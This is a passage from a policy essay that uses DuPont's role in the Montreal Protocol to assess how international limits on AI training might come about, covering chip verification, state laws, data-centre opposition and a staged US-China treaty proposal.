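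Other accounts emphasize DuPont's interests. Dialogue Earth reports that the company had about a quarter of the CFC market, patented a process for the leading substitute in 1980, and applied for more than twenty patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. In 1988 the head of its Freon division saw "a billion-pound market out there". CFCs earned DuPont only about 2 per cent of its revenue, so it could afford to stop selling them. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) adds that companies' technology and strategy helped shape the rules, whereas most accounts describe only how rules force companies to innovate.

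Substitutes alone can't explain the change, because DuPont had its patent in 1980 and fought controls for years afterwards. A critical case study, *DU PONT*, says the company stopped its research on alternatives once Reagan took office, knowing that no rules were coming. The alternatives cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them without a legal limit. As late as 1987 DuPont told Congress there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". It was objecting to rules for American companies only, which is compatible with lobbying for a treaty that would bind European producers too.

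DuPont's support also had limits. In March 1988, months after the signing, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

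Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) attribute the outcome to a combination of DuPont's economic interests, public alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. This explanation best fits the order of events, because news of the hole and the court deadline both came in the year before DuPont changed its position. Scientific evidence led to both, but it took a lawsuit and public alarm to make DuPont act on it.

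### Applying the sequence to AI

The same sequence for AI would run from experts to governments, and each link is weaker than it was for ozone.

| Link | Ozone | AI in late 2026 | Who could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts define a danger | Molina and Rowland's theory | Red lines, but leading scientists disagree about the cause | Scientists |
| Public bodies measure it | Ground stations, satellites, UNEP's comparison of models | Test results, with no score that obliges anyone to act | Safety institutes, if ministers ask them for thresholds |
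| Courts and insurers make it costly | A lawsuit with a deadline | Insurers exclude the risk, and large companies carry it themselves | Legislators and courts |
| Companies prefer common rules | DuPont from 1986 | Anthropic has a detailed plan, while others support the general aim or resist | Companies, their staff and chip makers |
| Governments agree | Cuts, with a trade ban on outsiders | A dialogue and an incident channel | Scientists and chip makers, through verification |

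In the ozone case, pressure came from a statute that let a private group sue a regulator, and insurers played no important part. The United States has no federal law that obliges an agency to limit dangerous AI, so campaigners cannot bring a similar suit. State laws are the closest thing to the threat DuPont faced in 1986. Two of the legislators behind such laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, will enter the House in January.

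Companies dislike following different rules in different states, so they might ask for a common rule, though not necessarily a strict one. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weak federal standard, as Leading the Future's donors would like, companies would have their common rule and no further reason to support a limit.

A harder problem is that AI developers have no substitute to sell. People bought CFCs to keep food cold, and another gas could do that. Most businesses that buy AI might be equally content with today's models or specialised ones, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running. But the developers' product is the next, more capable model. DuPont could give up CFCs, which made up 2 per cent of its sales, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except access to AI models. Kanchwala reports that Altman said OpenAI's recent slowdown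 put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

A chip maker might be better able to imitate DuPont. If a treaty allowed existing models to run but required tamper-resistant chips that report how their owners use them, data centres around the world would have to buy new hardware. Nvidia could profit from those sales, as DuPont hoped to profit from its patents. Huang has given no sign of wanting such a treaty, and would probably support one only if threatened with something worse, as DuPont was.

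Some of the damage from AI is already visible, and the attack on Hugging Face advanced the debate about pacing more than years of warnings had. But most voters come across AI through data centres, which use local land and water and raise electricity bills. The 43 cities that voted for restrictions therefore created a constituency that no AI safety theorist had planned for. Residents have a direct interest in fewer data centres, and their councils can refuse permits. This could slow construction and make computing power scarcer, but companies can build in other towns or countries, and cheaper electricity might satisfy residents without any limit on AI. Employees who describe failures inside the companies can give the public more direct evidence of the danger.

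Limits on CFCs were easy to verify because few factories made them and each government could report its production, imports and exports. AI chips also come from few factories, but counting them does not show how their owners use them. Inspectors would need to check in person, at least until someone develops reliable monitoring built into the chips, which university scientists from both countries could help test.

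Restricting chip sales could also work like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members, because countries outside an agreement would find it hard to get enough chips. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but China would face the same restrictions even if it accepted limits on training. To use chips this way, the United States would have to promise to sell them to members, and the defence agencies and China critics who support the controls would resist.

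### From shared research to limits, stage by stage

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty and describe how the two governments might get there from today's contacts. They call the sequence a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation" and say that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. Their governments share information about risks and begin research on verification.
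2. They give each other confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and the data centres behind them, and announce very large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate a ban on training above the threshold and test ways to check how chips are being used.
4. The treaty takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
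6. Governments allow its development under joint safeguards.

Scientists and safety institutes would lose little by supporting the first stage, since it brings them research money and work. Parts of this stage resemble what Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026, though neither has made the promise about cyberattacks. The second stage depends on the companies, which would have to tell their governments about training plans they now keep secret. American companies might accept this if the law protected their secrets and required the same of everyone. Military agencies would have to accept that a rival would learn where some of the data centres are.

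The second stage does not oblige anyone to start the third. Yearly reports would show each side how fast the other was moving, which could create pressure for limits but could equally encourage a race. The Vienna Convention had a similar gap, and governments filled it by ordering new talks when they signed. Governments could do the same for AI by setting a date in the research agreement for negotiations on limits. That would give scientists and institutes something to prepare for, and companies a reason to start looking for their equivalent of a CFC substitute.

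The third stage would need supporters among chip makers, who know how to build monitoring into their products, and among employees, who could report hidden training runs. The draft treaty protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum, though this would help an engineer who had already left China more than one still in Hangzhou.

The limits of the fourth stage are severe by current standards. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while the EU's strictest supervision starts only at ten times that size. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored building. These rules would affect university departments and small companies as well as frontier developers, and would turn many scientists who support the earlier stages into opponents.

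Amodei's plan relies first on the companies and brings in China last, whereas Scher and colleagues rely first on the American and Chinese governments. American companies would find Amodei's order easier to accept, but Chinese officials would find it harder, because others would have settled the terms before they joined. The Montreal rule on ratification could narrow this difference. Companies and democratic governments could agree on a limit that would take effect only when countries with, say, two-thirds of the world's AI computing power had joined. But if that threshold could be met without China, the rule would not reassure Americans who fear slowing down alone.

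Under either plan, defence and intelligence agencies would have to go from opposing limits to supporting them. Scher and colleagues expect these agencies to find hidden chips, and their treaty would permit, as a last resort, sabotage or even military strikes against a country that tried to build superintelligence. A defence ministry would have to let foreign inspectors check its computers while preparing to destroy those of another country. Officers might accept that if they came to see a rival's uncontrolled AI as a greater threat than a rival's lead. Some American advisers changed their minds in a similar way when they decided that missile defences were dangerous.
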